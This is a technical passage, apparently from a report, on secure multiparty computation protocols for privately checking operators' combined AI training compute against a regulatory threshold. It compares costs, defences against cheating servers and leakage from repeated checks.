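The tests stop at 18 binary digits because each server expands the entire tree, so the work doubles with every digit. At 32 digits, the last level alone would have over four billion seeds and take 69 gigabytes. The number of rounds also grows with the number of digits, n. Xing and colleagues count 16n + 7 rounds for one DCF key, which is 519 at 32 digits. The protocol assumes semi-honest servers.

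Sixteen bits are enough for a compute check. In units of 10^22 FLOP, California's threshold is 10,000 units, and the sign test works for totals up to 42,768 units. Three operators could each enter up to 14,256 units, which is more than the threshold. Rounding each entry to the nearest unit would change their total by at most 1.5 units, or 0.015% of the threshold.

Boyle and colleagues also mention running the dealer's ordinary procedure inside a general two-party protocol. This avoids expanding the whole tree, but the pseudorandom generator must then run on hidden values. At 32 digits, the procedure calls the generator 64 times, and each call produces about as much output as four AES encryptions. Half-gates garbling uses 218 kilobytes per encryption, so the garbled tables would take more than 50 megabytes.

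For a single comparison, both options are hard to justify. The servers could do the whole check with a garbled circuit of 31 AND gates and about 5,650 bytes of traffic. Xing and colleagues' key generation itself includes an ordinary secure comparison, to check whether adding the mask made the threshold wrap around. Generating keys this way moves the work to the offline phase without reducing it, which helps little when the check runs only a few times a year.

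### More than two servers

A designer might want three or more servers so that two of them can collude without exposing the total. The tree doesn't extend to this case. It hides the path to r because a server can't tell whether another server has the same seed, but two colluding servers could compare seeds and follow the path.

A scheme that Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai published in 2015 instead arranges the possible inputs in a grid. For 32-bit inputs, the grid could have 65,536 rows of 65,536 entries. The simplest case is a function that is nonzero at a single secret point. With three servers, the dealer creates four seeds for every row and hands them out in a new random order for each row, as follows.

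| Seed | In an ordinary row, goes to | In the row with the secret point, goes to |
|---|---|---|
| First | nobody | server 1 |
| Second | servers 2 and 3 | server 2 |
| Third | servers 1 and 3 | server 3 |
| Fourth | servers 1 and 2 | all three |

In either kind of row, each server has two seeds and any two servers have exactly one in common, so two colluding servers can't tell the rows apart. Each server expands its seeds and XORs the results. In an ordinary row, every seed goes to an even number of servers, so everything cancels when the servers' outputs are combined. In the row with the secret point, every seed goes to an odd number, which leaves a random-looking string that a correction word turns into the right entries.

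These keys grow quickly, because the number of seeds per row doubles with each additional server and the number of rows grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. *Compact Key Function Secret Sharing with Non-linear Decoder* (Kumar, Patranabis and Mukhopadhyay, 2024) gives the example of a one-point function with five servers, 32-digit inputs, and seeds and outputs of 256 bits. The 2015 scheme needs keys of 32 megabytes for this function. Riposte, an anonymous messaging system also from 2015, reduces this to 6 megabytes with public-key techniques, and the 2024 scheme reduces it to about 4.

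A comparison is harder, because the grid then has rows of all 1s, rows of all 0s and one mixed row. Kumar and colleagues handle this with three sets of correction words, which triples the public part of the key. In their five-server example, this would bring the total to about 8 megabytes. The saving requires whoever combines the output shares to make two extra comparisons and to be trusted. In the compute check, that would be the regulator, which the protocol is meant to keep from learning more than one bit.

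*DDH-based schemes for multi-party Function Secret Sharing* (Damie, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) avoids the trusted combiner by assuming that most of the servers are honest. Its keys grow with the cube root of the number of possible inputs, and it relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is standard in public-key cryptography. For one-point functions, its keys are a third of the size of the best practical alternatives with a million possible inputs, and a tenth with a billion. The method extends to comparisons with the same cube-root growth. Damie and colleagues also describe a 2025 scheme whose keys grow only with the number of digits in the input, but it depends on two new assumptions that cryptographers have yet to study in depth.

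Much of this work tries to solve a problem that the compute check doesn't have, which is that the older keys become enormous when the output is a large number. Damie and colleagues calculate that with five servers, a million possible inputs and 12-bit outputs, the 2015 scheme needs 10^18 bits. They point out that splitting the whole list would take far fewer.

The compute check outputs one bit and needs only 16 binary digits, so the full list has 65,536 one-bit entries and takes 8 kilobytes per server, however many servers there are. The dealer can shrink this for all but one server by giving each a 16-byte seed that expands into a random list. The remaining server gets a full list that makes the XOR of all the lists correct. If the dealer gives out full random lists instead of seeds, the scheme is perfectly secure even when all but one of the servers collude, provided that the dealer is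 honest.

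## Choosing a method by rounds, traffic and trust

All three methods give the correct threshold bit, so a designer can choose between them by the rounds and traffic they need and by whom the operators would have to trust. For a compute check, almost every design needs few enough rounds and little enough traffic to be practical, so the choice depends on trust.

### The costs side by side

The table compares five designs for a single comparison, assuming semi-honest servers. Traffic includes what the servers send each other and what any dealer sends them. Cells with two numbers give the values for k = 32 and k = 64. Each round takes 0.1 seconds, the time a message takes to arrive.

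| Design | Servers | Dealer | Online rounds | Online time | Online bytes | Offline bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit decomposition | 3 | No | 6 / 7 | 0.6 s / 0.7 s | 710 / 2,900 | 3,400 / 13,600 |
| Bit decomposition with a dealer | 2 | Yes | 2 | 0.2 s | 500 / 1,900 | 15,600 / 116,000 |
| Garbled circuit | 2 | No | 2 | 0.2 s | 2,500 / 5,100 | 3,100 / 6,100 |
| Three-round comparison | 2 | No | 3 | 0.3 s | 60 / 130 | 6,200 / 14,600 |
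| Function secret sharing | 2 | Yes | 1 | 0.1 s | 8 / 16 | 1,100 / 2,100 |

Every design also needs a last message to the regulator, which adds 0.1 seconds.

The figures for bit decomposition without a dealer follow from Malten and colleagues' formulas for the version with the least total traffic. The design with a dealer is Wang and colleagues' two-round protocol, with 31-bit and 61-bit primes. Lu and colleagues published the three-round comparison in 2025. The garbled circuit uses half-gates, and the function secret sharing keys have the size that Boyle and colleagues give.

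The slowest design takes under a second, and the one with the most traffic sends less data than a phone photo. A compute check doesn't need more than 32 digits. Going from 32 to 64 doubles the traffic of a garbled circuit but quadruples that of bit decomposition, because in bit decomposition the servers multiply twice as many numbers, each twice as long.

In every row, the offline phase takes more traffic than the online phase. Research papers tend to emphasize the online figure, which makes sense when a user is waiting for a reply. A quarterly compute check is less urgent, so the designer should add the two columns together.

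Malten and colleagues also worked out how to trade rounds against traffic. Their main idea is to compare two or more binary digits at a time. By their count, this cuts online traffic by more than half compared with the standard protocols whose rounds grow with the logarithm of the number of digits, and by two thirds compared with those that take a fixed number of rounds. Their three-round protocol, which compares three digits at a time, would halve the six rounds in the table but raise each server's total traffic from about 1,400 bytes to 2,600. These figures are calculated, and the paper gives no running times.

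The same formulas cover larger groups. The servers can send their messages to one coordinating server, which combines them and replies. This keeps each server's average traffic at about 1,400 bytes regardless of the number of servers, but doubles the rounds to 12, or 1.2 seconds. With only three servers, each can send its messages directly to the other two with about the same traffic.

Twenty operators could therefore each run a server with very little traffic, but any ten of them could pool their shares and reconstruct everyone's figures. The multiparty garbled circuit avoids this risk. It needs 3.2 megabytes per operator, over 2,000 times as much traffic, though a home internet connection would still carry that in seconds.

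### Measured speeds

Lu and colleagues wanted a short online phase between two servers without a dealer. As in the garbled circuit, the servers need only the carry into the top digit. In the running example, they test whether server 1's 72 (1001000 in binary) is greater than server 2's 73 (1001001).

The answer is server 1's digit at the first place where the two numbers differ. To find that place without revealing it, the servers compute shares of a result for each place. They count the differing digits from the top through that place, add 1, and subtract 2 if the digits there differ. The result is zero only at the first difference. In the example, the results are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The servers add an extra pair of differing digits at the end to cover the case where the numbers are equal.

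Server 1 then picks a random bit, say 1, and lists the places where its number has that digit. Server 2 learns whether the zero is on the list, but it can't tell which places are listed, because server 1 shuffles them, adds dummy entries and multiplies each value by a random number. Here the zero isn't on the list, so server 1's digit at the first difference is 0, and 72 is not greater than 73. Server 2 doesn't know which bit server 1 picked, and server 1 doesn't know whether the zero was on its list, so neither learns the answer.

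Lu and colleagues timed this protocol against others on a simulated network with a 10-megabit line and a 100-millisecond round trip. The table gives the time in seconds for 10,000 simultaneous comparisons. ABY is an older two-party framework that switches between secret sharing and garbled circuits.

| Design | Online, 32 digits | Total, 32 digits | Online, 64 digits | Total, 64 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
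| Garbled circuit | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| ABY | 2.2 | 9.3 | 4.3 | 13.8 |
| Three-round comparison | 0.5 | 18.8 | 0.7 | 47.1 |

Lu and colleagues say their comparison is six times as fast as a garbled circuit, but that counts only the online phase. With the offline phase included, the garbled circuit was about four times as fast as their comparison at 32 digits and seven times as fast at 64.

The ranking is the same for smaller batches. For 100 comparisons of 32-digit numbers, the garbled circuit took 0.8 seconds and the three-round comparison took 2.9 seconds, of which 0.4 were online. The garbled circuit took four times as long as expected from its two rounds, presumably because the program also had to set up its oblivious transfers.

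The same tests included function secret sharing without a dealer, which meant the servers had to make the keys themselves. With the keys in place, 10,000 comparisons of 32-digit numbers took 0.9 seconds. But Lu and colleagues could finish making the keys only for numbers of up to 16 digits. For 10,000 comparisons at that length, key generation took more than 58 hours.

Wang and colleagues compared their dealer-assisted protocols with Rabbit, the 2021 protocol that counts wraps. On a simulated slow network with a 100-millisecond delay, a 100-megabit line and 1% packet loss, their protocol took 6.1 seconds for 10,000 comparisons of 32-digit numbers in a ring, and Rabbit took 13.3. With protection against malicious servers, the times were 11.4 and 27.3 seconds. Across all eight combinations of two number lengths, two kinds of attacker and two networks, their protocol was between 1.79 and 2.78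 times as fast as Rabbit.

They also report a speedup of 19.4 times over Rabbit, but only for the two-round protocol with a 61-digit prime, semi-honest servers, a slow network and a small batch. On a fast local network, Rabbit was faster with that prime at every batch size tested. A compute check is a small batch on a slow network, so the larger speedup is the relevant one. But the two-round protocol needs at least 0.2 seconds at the slow network's delay, so Rabbit would take about four seconds or more, and the dealer saves only seconds.

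### Two workloads

If fifty developers are each checked once a quarter, that makes 200 comparisons a year. A larger programme might check every big cloud customer daily to find developers that never reported anything. With 10,000 customers, that is 3.65 million comparisons a year. The operators would need a common list of customers, and each would enter 0 for those it doesn't serve.

| Design (k = 32) | Traffic for 200 checks a year | Traffic for 10,000 checks a day |
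|---|---|---|
| Bit decomposition | 0.8 MB per year | 41 MB per day |
| Bit decomposition with a dealer | 3.2 MB per year | 161 MB per day |
| Garbled circuit | 1.1 MB per year | 56 MB per day |
| Three-round comparison | 1.3 MB per year | 63 MB per day |
| Function secret sharing | 0.2 MB per year | 11 MB per day |

With quarterly checks, a year's traffic in any of these designs would fit in an email attachment. If twenty operators used the multiparty garbled circuit instead, each would send about 640 megabytes a year, which takes about half a second on a 10-gigabit line.

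Even the heaviest design in the table would finish the daily checks in just over two minutes on a 10-megabit line. The garbled circuit would do better than the table suggests, because oblivious transfer extension spreads the public-key work over the whole batch. In Lu and colleagues' tests it sent about 1.5 kilobytes per comparison, or 15 megabytes a day, so a 10-megabit line could carry about 70 million comparisons a day. The operators' own messages are also small, totaling 1.6 megabytes if twenty operators each send a four-byte share to each of two servers for every customer.

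Delay doesn't grow with the number of customers, because the comparisons are independent. The servers can pack all 10,000 messages for a round into one, so bit decomposition still takes six rounds.

Resource use rules out only one of the designs discussed so far, function secret sharing with keys that the servers make themselves. If making 10,000 keys takes more than 58 hours, the servers can't keep up with daily checks. Boyle and colleagues recommend function secret sharing when communication is easier to provide offline than online, or when delay is the bottleneck. Neither condition holds for a compute check, though both can hold for a private machine-learning service, which may run huge numbers of comparisons while a user waits.

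Keeping masks secret gets harder as the number of checks grows. For 3.65 million checks a year, a dealer would hand out about four gigabytes of keys, and anyone who stole its masks and had a record of the masked values could work out every customer's total for every day. In a garbled circuit, the garbler can make the labels just before using them and delete them right after. Frequent checks therefore strengthen the case against using a dealer, even though the traffic is easy to handle.

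### Systems that have run on private data

The Danish beet auction of 2008 had to find the market clearing price, at which total demand meets total supply. This meant adding up hidden bids and comparing the totals, which is close to what a compute check does. The farmers learned the price, but their individual bids stayed secret.

According to Malten and colleagues, Norway later used a more advanced version of the same platform to sell about $100 million of mobile spectrum. They also describe a 2015 project in which the Estonian Tax and Customs Board estimated VAT fraud by comparing companies' confidential purchase and sales records. The Estonian case is the closest of these to AI regulation, because a public authority wanted an answer about companies that had reasons to keep their figures private.

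*SEPIA* (Burkhart, Strasser and colleagues, 2009) describes software that lets computer networks pool security data. Each network splits its figures into shares and sends them to a smaller group of servers, as operators would. The servers disclose an alert only if enough networks reported it and its total weight reaches a threshold. This reveals attacks that several networks have seen while hiding alerts that only one received.

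When both conditions hold, the servers release the alert, its total weight, and the number and names of the networks that reported it. They keep each network's own weight hidden. In a test with 25 networks, nine servers and 30 artificial alerts per network, the servers processed each five-minute window of data in less than three and a half minutes. This took about 1,100 comparisons and far more equality tests.

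Burkhart and colleagues ran the software on real traffic from 17 organisations connected to the Swiss academic network, covering 11 days around a worldwide Skype outage in 2007. The runs released totals, counts of distinct items and a measure of how evenly traffic was spread. They didn't use secure comparison, but they show that organisations gain something from a pooled figure. One of the most affected organisations could have learned of the outage almost a day before it showed up in its own data.

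To speed up the software's comparisons, Burkhart and colleagues replaced one step of Nishide and Ohta's protocol. For 32-digit numbers, this cut the multiplications from 8,933 to 773 but raised the rounds from 15 to 74. Multiplications matter more than rounds when the servers run many comparisons at once. With five servers and 32-digit numbers, the software did 86 comparisons per second, against about 2.4 for each of two general-purpose frameworks of the time. At 86 per second, the daily check on 10,000 customers would have taken about two minutes on 2009 hardware. For a single check on a slow network, the 74 rounds would take 7.4 seconds, which is still acceptable.

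*Distributed Privacy-Preserving Monitoring* (Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2026) describes a design even closer to a repeated compute check. It splits a monitor among three computers, and the system under observation sends each of them a share of its latest data. The computers keep a running record, also split into shares, and update it at every step. They reveal only one bit, which shows whether the system has broken a rule.

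One of their test cases is an office building with two types of employee, where the number of type A employees inside must never fall below the number of type B. Every door reports how many of each type came in and went out, so the computers add up hidden counts from all the doors and then compare the two totals. The compute check is almost the same, with operators in place of doors.

| Number of doors | Time per step | Data per step |
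|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.070 s | 0.013 MB |
| 100 | 0.084 s | 0.076 MB |
| 1,000 | 0.177 s | 0.583 MB |

With a hundred times as many doors, the computation took only two and a half times as long, because extra doors require more additions but no more comparisons. Adding operators to a compute check would have the same effect.

The running record would also suit a rule about cumulative compute. Operators could report only the compute they had supplied since the last check, and the servers would add it to their shares of the total.

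Karimi and colleagues report that their protocol runs 100 to 250 times faster than an earlier system that used garbled circuits, which needed at least 18 seconds per step. This is not a reason to avoid garbled circuits for a compute check, because the earlier system also used additional cryptography to keep the rule secret from the system under observation, and the threshold for AI compute is public. The speed also depends on a trust assumption. The protocol is meant to protect the data as long as one computer is honest, but in the tests any two of the three computers could reconstruct it. All four test scenarios were benchmarks, so the software has not yet run on a real organisation's data.

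### Which design fits which arrangement

The main question the measurements leave open is who would have to collude to expose an operator's figure. A third server improves secrecy only if the protocol still protects the figures when two of the three collude. In the three-server version of bit decomposition, any two servers can reconstruct everything, so the operators must trust that none of the three possible pairs will collude. With two servers, they have to trust only one pair.

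The following steps go from the simplest arrangement to the most demanding.

1. Ask the operators whether they would all let one body see their figures. If they would, that body can do the sum.
2. If they wouldn't, look for two organisations that every operator trusts not to collude with each other, such as an audit firm and a national standards institute. They can run a garbled circuit with half-gates and 32-digit numbers. Competing operators and the regulator are poor choices for this role.
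3. If the operators can't agree on a pair, choose three organisations and run the multiparty garbled circuit among them. All three would have to collude to expose a figure.
4. If some operators won't trust any outside server, all the operators can run the multiparty garbled circuit themselves, provided they can all be online at the same time. The regulator can join as another party without weakening anyone's protection.
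5. Use bit decomposition with an honest majority if the checks are frequent and the servers keep a running total for months or years. With two servers that hold additive shares, the total is lost if one of them loses its data. With three servers that use the sharing scheme in Burkhart and colleagues' software, any two can restore it. The operators have to accept that any two can also read it.
6. Consider a dealer only if a suitable one already exists. Boyle and colleagues mention that a third party or partly trusted hardware could do the job.

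## Catching a wrong answer when there is no total to check

The overheads compared so far are for servers that follow the protocol. A server that cheats or runs faulty software can produce a wrong threshold bit, which looks the same as a right one. A regulator would question a reported total of 3 units for a model that took months to train, but would have no reason to question a threshold bit of 0.

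### Two ways to change the answer

In the earlier tampering example, server 2 lowered its column sum by 10. That raised its share of D from 115 to 125, so the shares added up to 8 instead of 254 and the threshold bit was 0. This effectively raised the threshold from 100 to 110, and server 2 didn't need to know the total to do it. Only developers with totals from 101 to 110 would get a wrong answer, so the change could go unnoticed for years. A programmer who mistyped the threshold as 110 would cause the same error.

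The last message is just as easy to tamper with. With function secret sharing, a server can invert the answer by flipping its output share, whatever the total is and without knowing the answer. For example, if the servers hold the output bits 0 and 1, the answer is 1, but it becomes 0 if the first server sends 1 instead of 0.

### Authentication codes on shares

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. In secure computation, the servers hold shares of a key α that none of them knows. For each hidden number x, they hold shares of both x and its tag αx. They can add two hidden numbers and their tags without exchanging messages.

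An operator can't tag its own figure, because it doesn't know α either. Instead, the servers reveal to operator A a random number, say 60, that already has a tag. A, whose figure is 41, announces 41 − 60 = −19, and the servers add −19 to the secret-shared 60 and adjust the tag to match.

The servers check the tags whenever they open a number. For example, in arithmetic modulo 257, if D is 255 and the mask r is 77, the servers open c = 75. If the key α is 33, the tag of c is 33 × 75 = 2,475, which wraps to 162. Each server multiplies its share of the key by the opened c and subtracts its share of the tag. The results add up to zero if c is genuine. If server 2 has added 10 to its share of c, the servers open 85 instead, and the results no longer add up to zero.

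| | Share of α | Share of the tag | Result if c = 75 | Result if c = 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 12 | 100 | 29 | 149 |
| Server 2 | 200 | 40 | 54 | 255 |
| Server 3 | 78 | 22 | 174 | 183 |
| Sum modulo 257 | 33 | 162 | 0 | 73 |

To hide the change, server 2 would have to raise its share of the tag by 73, which is 10 × 33 after wrapping. It doesn't know α, so it has to guess, with a 1 in 257 chance of success. With a prime near 2^61, the chance is about one in two billion billion. The servers seal their results before revealing them, so that the last server to reveal can't pick a number that makes the sum zero.

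Arithmetic modulo 2^k weakens the check. Modulo 256, a server that adds 128 to its share of D must add 128 × α to its share of the tag to pass the check. That is 0 if α is even and 128 if α is odd, so a guess succeeds half the time. This is especially serious for a compute check because adding 128 to D flips its top binary digit, which inverts the threshold bit. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK*, a survey of secure computation protocols, that the usual remedy is to lengthen every number, including the key. With 40 extra binary digits, 32-digit shares grow to 72 digits. By a bound from Boyle and colleagues, cheating then goes undetected at most about once in 27 billion attempts.

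A valid tag shows that nobody changed a number after the servers received it, but not that the number was right to begin with, as Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*. The earlier multiplication of 6 by 7 used the random numbers 10, 3 and 30. If a dealer handed out 10, 3 and 31 with correct tags, the servers would get 43 and every check would pass. De Viti and colleagues describe a defence called sacrifice, in which the servers open a random selection of these triples of random numbers to check that they are consistent, and use the rest for the actual computation.

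If most of the servers are honest, the shares alone can also expose tampering. In Shamir's secret sharing scheme, the secret is the point where a random line crosses the vertical axis, and each server holds one other point on the line. If D is 255 and the line rises by 20 each step, the three servers hold 18, 38 and 58 modulo 257. Any two points determine the line, so the third is a check. If server 2 reports 48, the three points no longer lie on a line. Multiplying two shared numbers turns the line into a curve that takes all three points to determine, so no point is left over as a check. *Combining Shamir & Additive Secret Sharing to Improve Efficiency of SMC Primitives* (Goss, 2020) describes how to protect whole computations by running Shamir and additive shares in parallel, provided that fewer than half the servers cheat.

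These protections don't always make a protocol slower. De Viti and colleagues ran batches of comparisons over links of different speeds. On slow links, an honest-majority protocol with protection against malicious servers was faster than an ordinary garbled circuit without that protection, because the garbled circuit sent much more data.

### A garbler who encrypts the wrong circuit

A garbled table hides a gate's logic from the evaluator, so the evaluator can't see whether the garbler encrypted the right gate. In the lecture notes *Authenticated Garbling* (Heath, 2025), a dishonest garbler replaces an AND gate with an OR gate. With u = 200 and v = 54, the AND gate in the 64s column has inputs 1 and 0 and should output 0, meaning no carry. An OR gate outputs 1, which carries into the top column and changes the threshold bit from 1 to 0.

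The older defence is cut-and-choose. The garbler makes many garbled copies of the circuit, the evaluator picks some at random, and the garbler reveals how it made them. If these are all correct, the evaluator runs the others. De Viti and colleagues say this takes 40 or more circuits to keep the chance of undetected cheating to no more than one in a trillion. That adds a lot of overhead to a large computation, but 40 copies of the compute check's 992-byte circuit take only 40 kilobytes. The evaluator also needs proof that the garbler entered the same number in every copy.

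Authenticated garbling, the technique behind the multiparty design, needs only one circuit, because the evaluator can tell from the tags when it has decrypted an altered row. *Actively Secure Half-Gates with Minimum Overhead under Duplex Networks* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cut total traffic to 300 bits per AND gate, compared with 256 for half-gates. Those are averages for large circuits. With only 31 gates, the fixed setup would probably account for most of the traffic.

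### Keys with a second output

With function secret sharing, the dealer can supply a second pair of keys whose outputs add up to α times the result from the first pair. Before releasing anything, the servers check that the two results have this relationship, using a small protocol that is secure against malicious servers. Boyle and colleagues show that if the arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, a cheating server goes undetected with probability at most about 3/p. The result has to be a number modulo p because a one-bit output is too short for a useful tag.

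Xue, Li and colleagues estimate that authentication makes the dealer's material 2.2 times as large, based on one query to the language model BERT-Base. At that ratio, the compute check's two keys would grow from about 1.1 to 2.4 kilobytes.

All this assumes that the dealer made the keys correctly. *Lightweight, Verifiable Function Secret Sharing and its Applications* (de Castro and Polychroniadou, 2021) describes a way for the two servers to test a pair of keys by comparing two short strings, 32 bytes each at the usual security level. The test covers functions that are nonzero at one or a few secret points, and it doesn't check that a server later uses its key properly.

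Xue, Liu and colleagues (2026) also cover comparisons in *Actively Secure Two-Party Function Secret Sharing with Dynamic Cross-Phase Verification*. In their protocol, two servers make the keys without a dealer, prove them correct and get tagged outputs. For a one-point function with 16-digit inputs, making a key took 5.7 milliseconds and certifying it took 3.3. Over a link with a 50-millisecond round trip, a whole session took 1.15 seconds, whether the servers certified one key or 64.

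### Protecting the answer itself

The output bit needs a tag that the regulator can verify. The tag is the bit multiplied by a secret number α, which the servers hold in shares. The servers can send the regulator their shares of the bit and of its tag, and reveal their shares of α only after the regulator has received both. If the bit is 1 and α is 33, the tag is 33. A server that subtracts 1 from its share of the bit changes the bit to 0, but the tag is still 33 when it should be 0. Because the check reveals α, the servers need a new one for the next check.

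In a garbled circuit, the full output label protects the answer from a dishonest evaluator. *Foundations of Garbled Circuits* (Hoang, 2013) treats this property, called authenticity, as a separate requirement from privacy, so a designer should confirm that the chosen scheme has both.

### When stopping gives something away

When a check fails, the honest servers stop, which cryptographers call aborting. If a secret affects whether they abort, then seeing whether they abort reveals part of that secret.

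Heath describes how a garbler can exploit this. Suppose server 1 garbles the circuit with four-row tables and spoils the rows for the lowest column that apply when v is odd. If v is odd, the evaluator gets a meaningless label and the check fails. Here v is 54, so the check succeeds, and server 1 learns that v is even. Since it knows that u is 200, it also learns that the total is even. Authenticated garbling prevents this leak by masking the inputs to each gate with random bits that neither server knows. A spoiled row may still cause an abort, but whether it does is now random and independent of the inputs.

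The same kind of leak appeared in tests of the dealer-free keys. Xue, Liu and colleagues injected seven kinds of cheating into key generation and other steps. Their checks always caught six of them, but caught the seventh in only 105 of 200 trials, exactly those in which the secret digit under attack was 1. In the compute check, that digit would belong to the mask r. A server whose attack on the top digit went undetected would know that r is below 128. After seeing c = 75, it could conclude that the total lies between 25 and 152.

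Boyle and colleagues guard against another version of this leak by having the servers also check that nobody has altered a share of α. Otherwise, a server could change its share on purpose, and the tags would match only if every hidden value was zero. If the threshold bit were the only value under the check, whether the protocol aborted would reveal it.

Tampering can leak information about the total even when nobody detects it. As Xue, Li and colleagues note, an error added to a share flips a comparison only if the hidden number is close enough to the threshold. If whoever controls server 2 adds 10 and later sees from the regulator's behaviour that the answer changed, they know the total is between 101 and 110.

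A server may also abort to suppress a particular answer. In Wang and colleagues' model, the attacker sees an opened value first and then decides whether the others get it. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), which describes how to produce digital signatures jointly, accepts the same weakness in a step that outputs a single bit. For the compute check, the servers should send their output shares straight to the regulator and never open the bit among themselves. A server can still refuse to send its share, but it has to decide without knowing the answer.

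No protocol can guarantee an answer when half or more of the servers may be malicious. De Viti and colleagues mention a weaker guarantee, identifiable abort, which exposes at least one cheater when the protocol aborts. In *Efficient Secure Computation for Real-world Settings and Security Models*, Malozemoff (2016) improves protocols in which cheating sometimes succeeds, but an honest party that detects it gets a certificate proving who cheated. These protocols suit companies that have contracts and reputations to lose. The regulator should investigate an abort before anyone reruns the check, because each rerun gives a cheating server another chance to learn something.

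### Planted inputs, second runs and sealed records

Tags and authenticated tables show that the servers followed the program, but not that the program was correct. If every server has the wrong threshold in its settings, every tag will still verify.

An auditor can catch such mistakes with planted inputs, giving the operators made-up figures for some runs and comparing the bits with the known answers. Totals far from the threshold can miss a mistake. For example, totals of 60 and 150 would give the right answers even if the threshold had moved to 110. Totals of 100 and 101 together catch every constant that a server could add to its share of D modulo 256. If the constant is between 1 and 128, the total of 101 gives 0 instead of 1. If it is between 129 and 255, which amounts to subtracting, the total of 100 gives 1 instead of 0.

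Planted runs also deter cheating, because shares of a made-up figure look as random as shares of a real one. Suppose an auditor mixes 50 planted runs with 50 real ones. A server that flips the answer in one random run has a 50% chance of picking a planted run. If it flips five, the chance of picking at least one planted run is 97%. The runs have to be labelled with numbers instead of developers' names, or a server could single out the developer it wants to help. Outside organisations have to run the servers, because an operator that runs one knows whether its own figure is real.

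A second run by a different set of servers catches faults that affect only one set, especially if the two sets use software from different programmers. The operators must split their figures into new shares for the second run, and each additional set is another group of organisations that could collude to expose the figures. Only the auditor should learn whether the two answers match. Otherwise a set that had secretly moved the threshold from 100 to 110 could infer from a mismatch that the total was between those values. Cui and colleagues describe the same problem in dual execution, in which two servers garble the circuit for each other and compare results. The ordinary version can leak one bit, which is all the compute check is supposed to reveal. They avoid the leak by comparing every wire.

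The operators can leave commitments for use in disputes. A commitment is a sealed record that an operator can open later but can't change. A simple one is a hash of a number together with a long random string. Without the random string, anyone could hash every possible number and look for a match.

1. Before the run, operator A commits to each of its three shares, 200, 17 and 80, and sends the signed commitments to the regulator and the servers.
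2. A sends each server its share and the matching random string. The server refuses to start if they don't fit the commitment.
3. If someone later disputes the bit, the operators open their commitments to an auditor. A's shares add up to 41 after wrapping, and the auditor recomputes the total of 102 and the correct bit, 1.
4. If the servers also committed to their shares of the mask and signed their messages, the auditor can find the one that cheated. Server 2 should have sent 115 + 60 = 175, and its signed message would show 185.

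Commitments can also enforce the limit on inputs that prevents wraparound errors. In *Prime Match* (2023), a system for matching inventories privately, each party commits to its number and to shares of its binary digits, then proves that every digit is 0 or 1. If the compute check allowed each operator six binary digits, no operator could enter more than 63, which is below the limit of 76 in the running example.

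None of these measures detects an operator that submits a false figure. If A enters 20 instead of 41, every tag verifies, the planted runs give the right answers, and a second set of servers gets the same wrong bit. When A opens its commitments, they contain 20. If billing records or chip logs later exposed the false figure, the signed commitment would stop A from claiming it had entered 41.

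## Limiting what repeated checks reveal

The methods so far protect the operators' figures while the servers compute, but the regulator is meant to see the threshold bit. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (2022) notes that secure protocols do not limit what people can infer about the inputs from the result. One bit about one total usually reveals little, but several bits about the same total, or about related totals, can together reveal the total itself, even if every server is honest.

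### Four ways the answers add up

The simplest way to learn more from repeated checks is to move the threshold. Suppose the regulator may choose T for each check and knows that the total is below 131,072 units of 10^21 FLOP. In these units, California's threshold is 100,000 and the running example's total is 102,000. The regulator first sets T to the middle of the range, and each result halves the range that remains.

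| Check | Threshold | Bit | Totals still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65,535 | 1 | 65,536 to 131,071 |
| 2 | 98,303 | 1 | 98,304 to 131,071 |
| 3 | 114,687 | 0 | 98,304 to 114,687 |
| 4 | 106,495 | 0 | 98,304 to 106,495 |
| 5 | 102,399 | 0 | 98,304 to 102,399 |

Since 131,072 is 2^17, this binary search finds the exact total in 17 checks. After four, the remaining range is 8% of the total, which is narrower than the 30% margin the Commission allows developers in their own estimates. Polakis, in a talk on finding the users of location apps, models one kind of app as an oracle that reveals only whether a person is within a distance X. An attacker who can choose X is in the same position as a regulator who can choose T.

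With a fixed threshold, the dates of the checks can also narrow down the total. Cumulative training compute never falls, so the bit changes at most once, from 0 to 1. Suppose the threshold is 100 units of 10^24 FLOP and the three operators together supply a steady 3 units a week, roughly what 10,000 H100 chips deliver at the utilisation assumed earlier. The total is 99 units after 33 weeks and 102 after 34, so weekly checks first return 1 in week 34. An observer who knows when training started, and assumes steady use, can conclude that the developer used between 2.94 and 3.03 units a week. That implies a total of 100 to 103 units by week 34 and a cluster of about 9,800 to 10,100 chips. Less frequent checks reveal less about the total, but they also report the crossing later.

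| Time between checks | Day of the first 1 | Inferred total that day | Inferred weekly use | Days since the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 234 | 100 to 100.4 | 2.99 to 3.00 | 1 |
| 1 week | 238 | 100 to 103 | 2.94 to 3.03 | 5 |
| 4 weeks | 252 | 100 to 112.5 | 2.78 to 3.13 | 19 |
| 13 weeks | 273 | 100 to 150 | 2.56 to 3.85 | 40 |

An operator can learn more from the bit than an outsider can, because it knows its own input. Operator A supplied 41 units, so a 1 means that B and C together supplied at least 60, and a 0 means that they supplied at most 59. They supplied 61. Mardziel, Hicks and colleagues (2012), in *Knowledge-Oriented Secure Multiparty Computation*, show how much this depends on the input with an example in which two parties each hold a number from 1 to 10 and learn whether the first is at most the second. If the second party holds 5, it is left with five candidates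 for the first number whatever the answer. If it holds 1 and the answer is yes, it knows the first number exactly. In the compute check, an operator that supplied 100 units and saw a 0 would know that nobody else had supplied anything. An operator that supplied 101 would learn nothing, because its own input already guarantees a 1.

The fourth way is to compare two checks that differ in only one contribution. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* gives a medical example. One query counts the people in a database who have the sickle cell trait, and another counts those who have it and aren't called Mr. X. The difference between the two counts shows whether Mr. X has the trait. Dwork adds that encrypting the database would not help, because the leak occurs even when the database works correctly.

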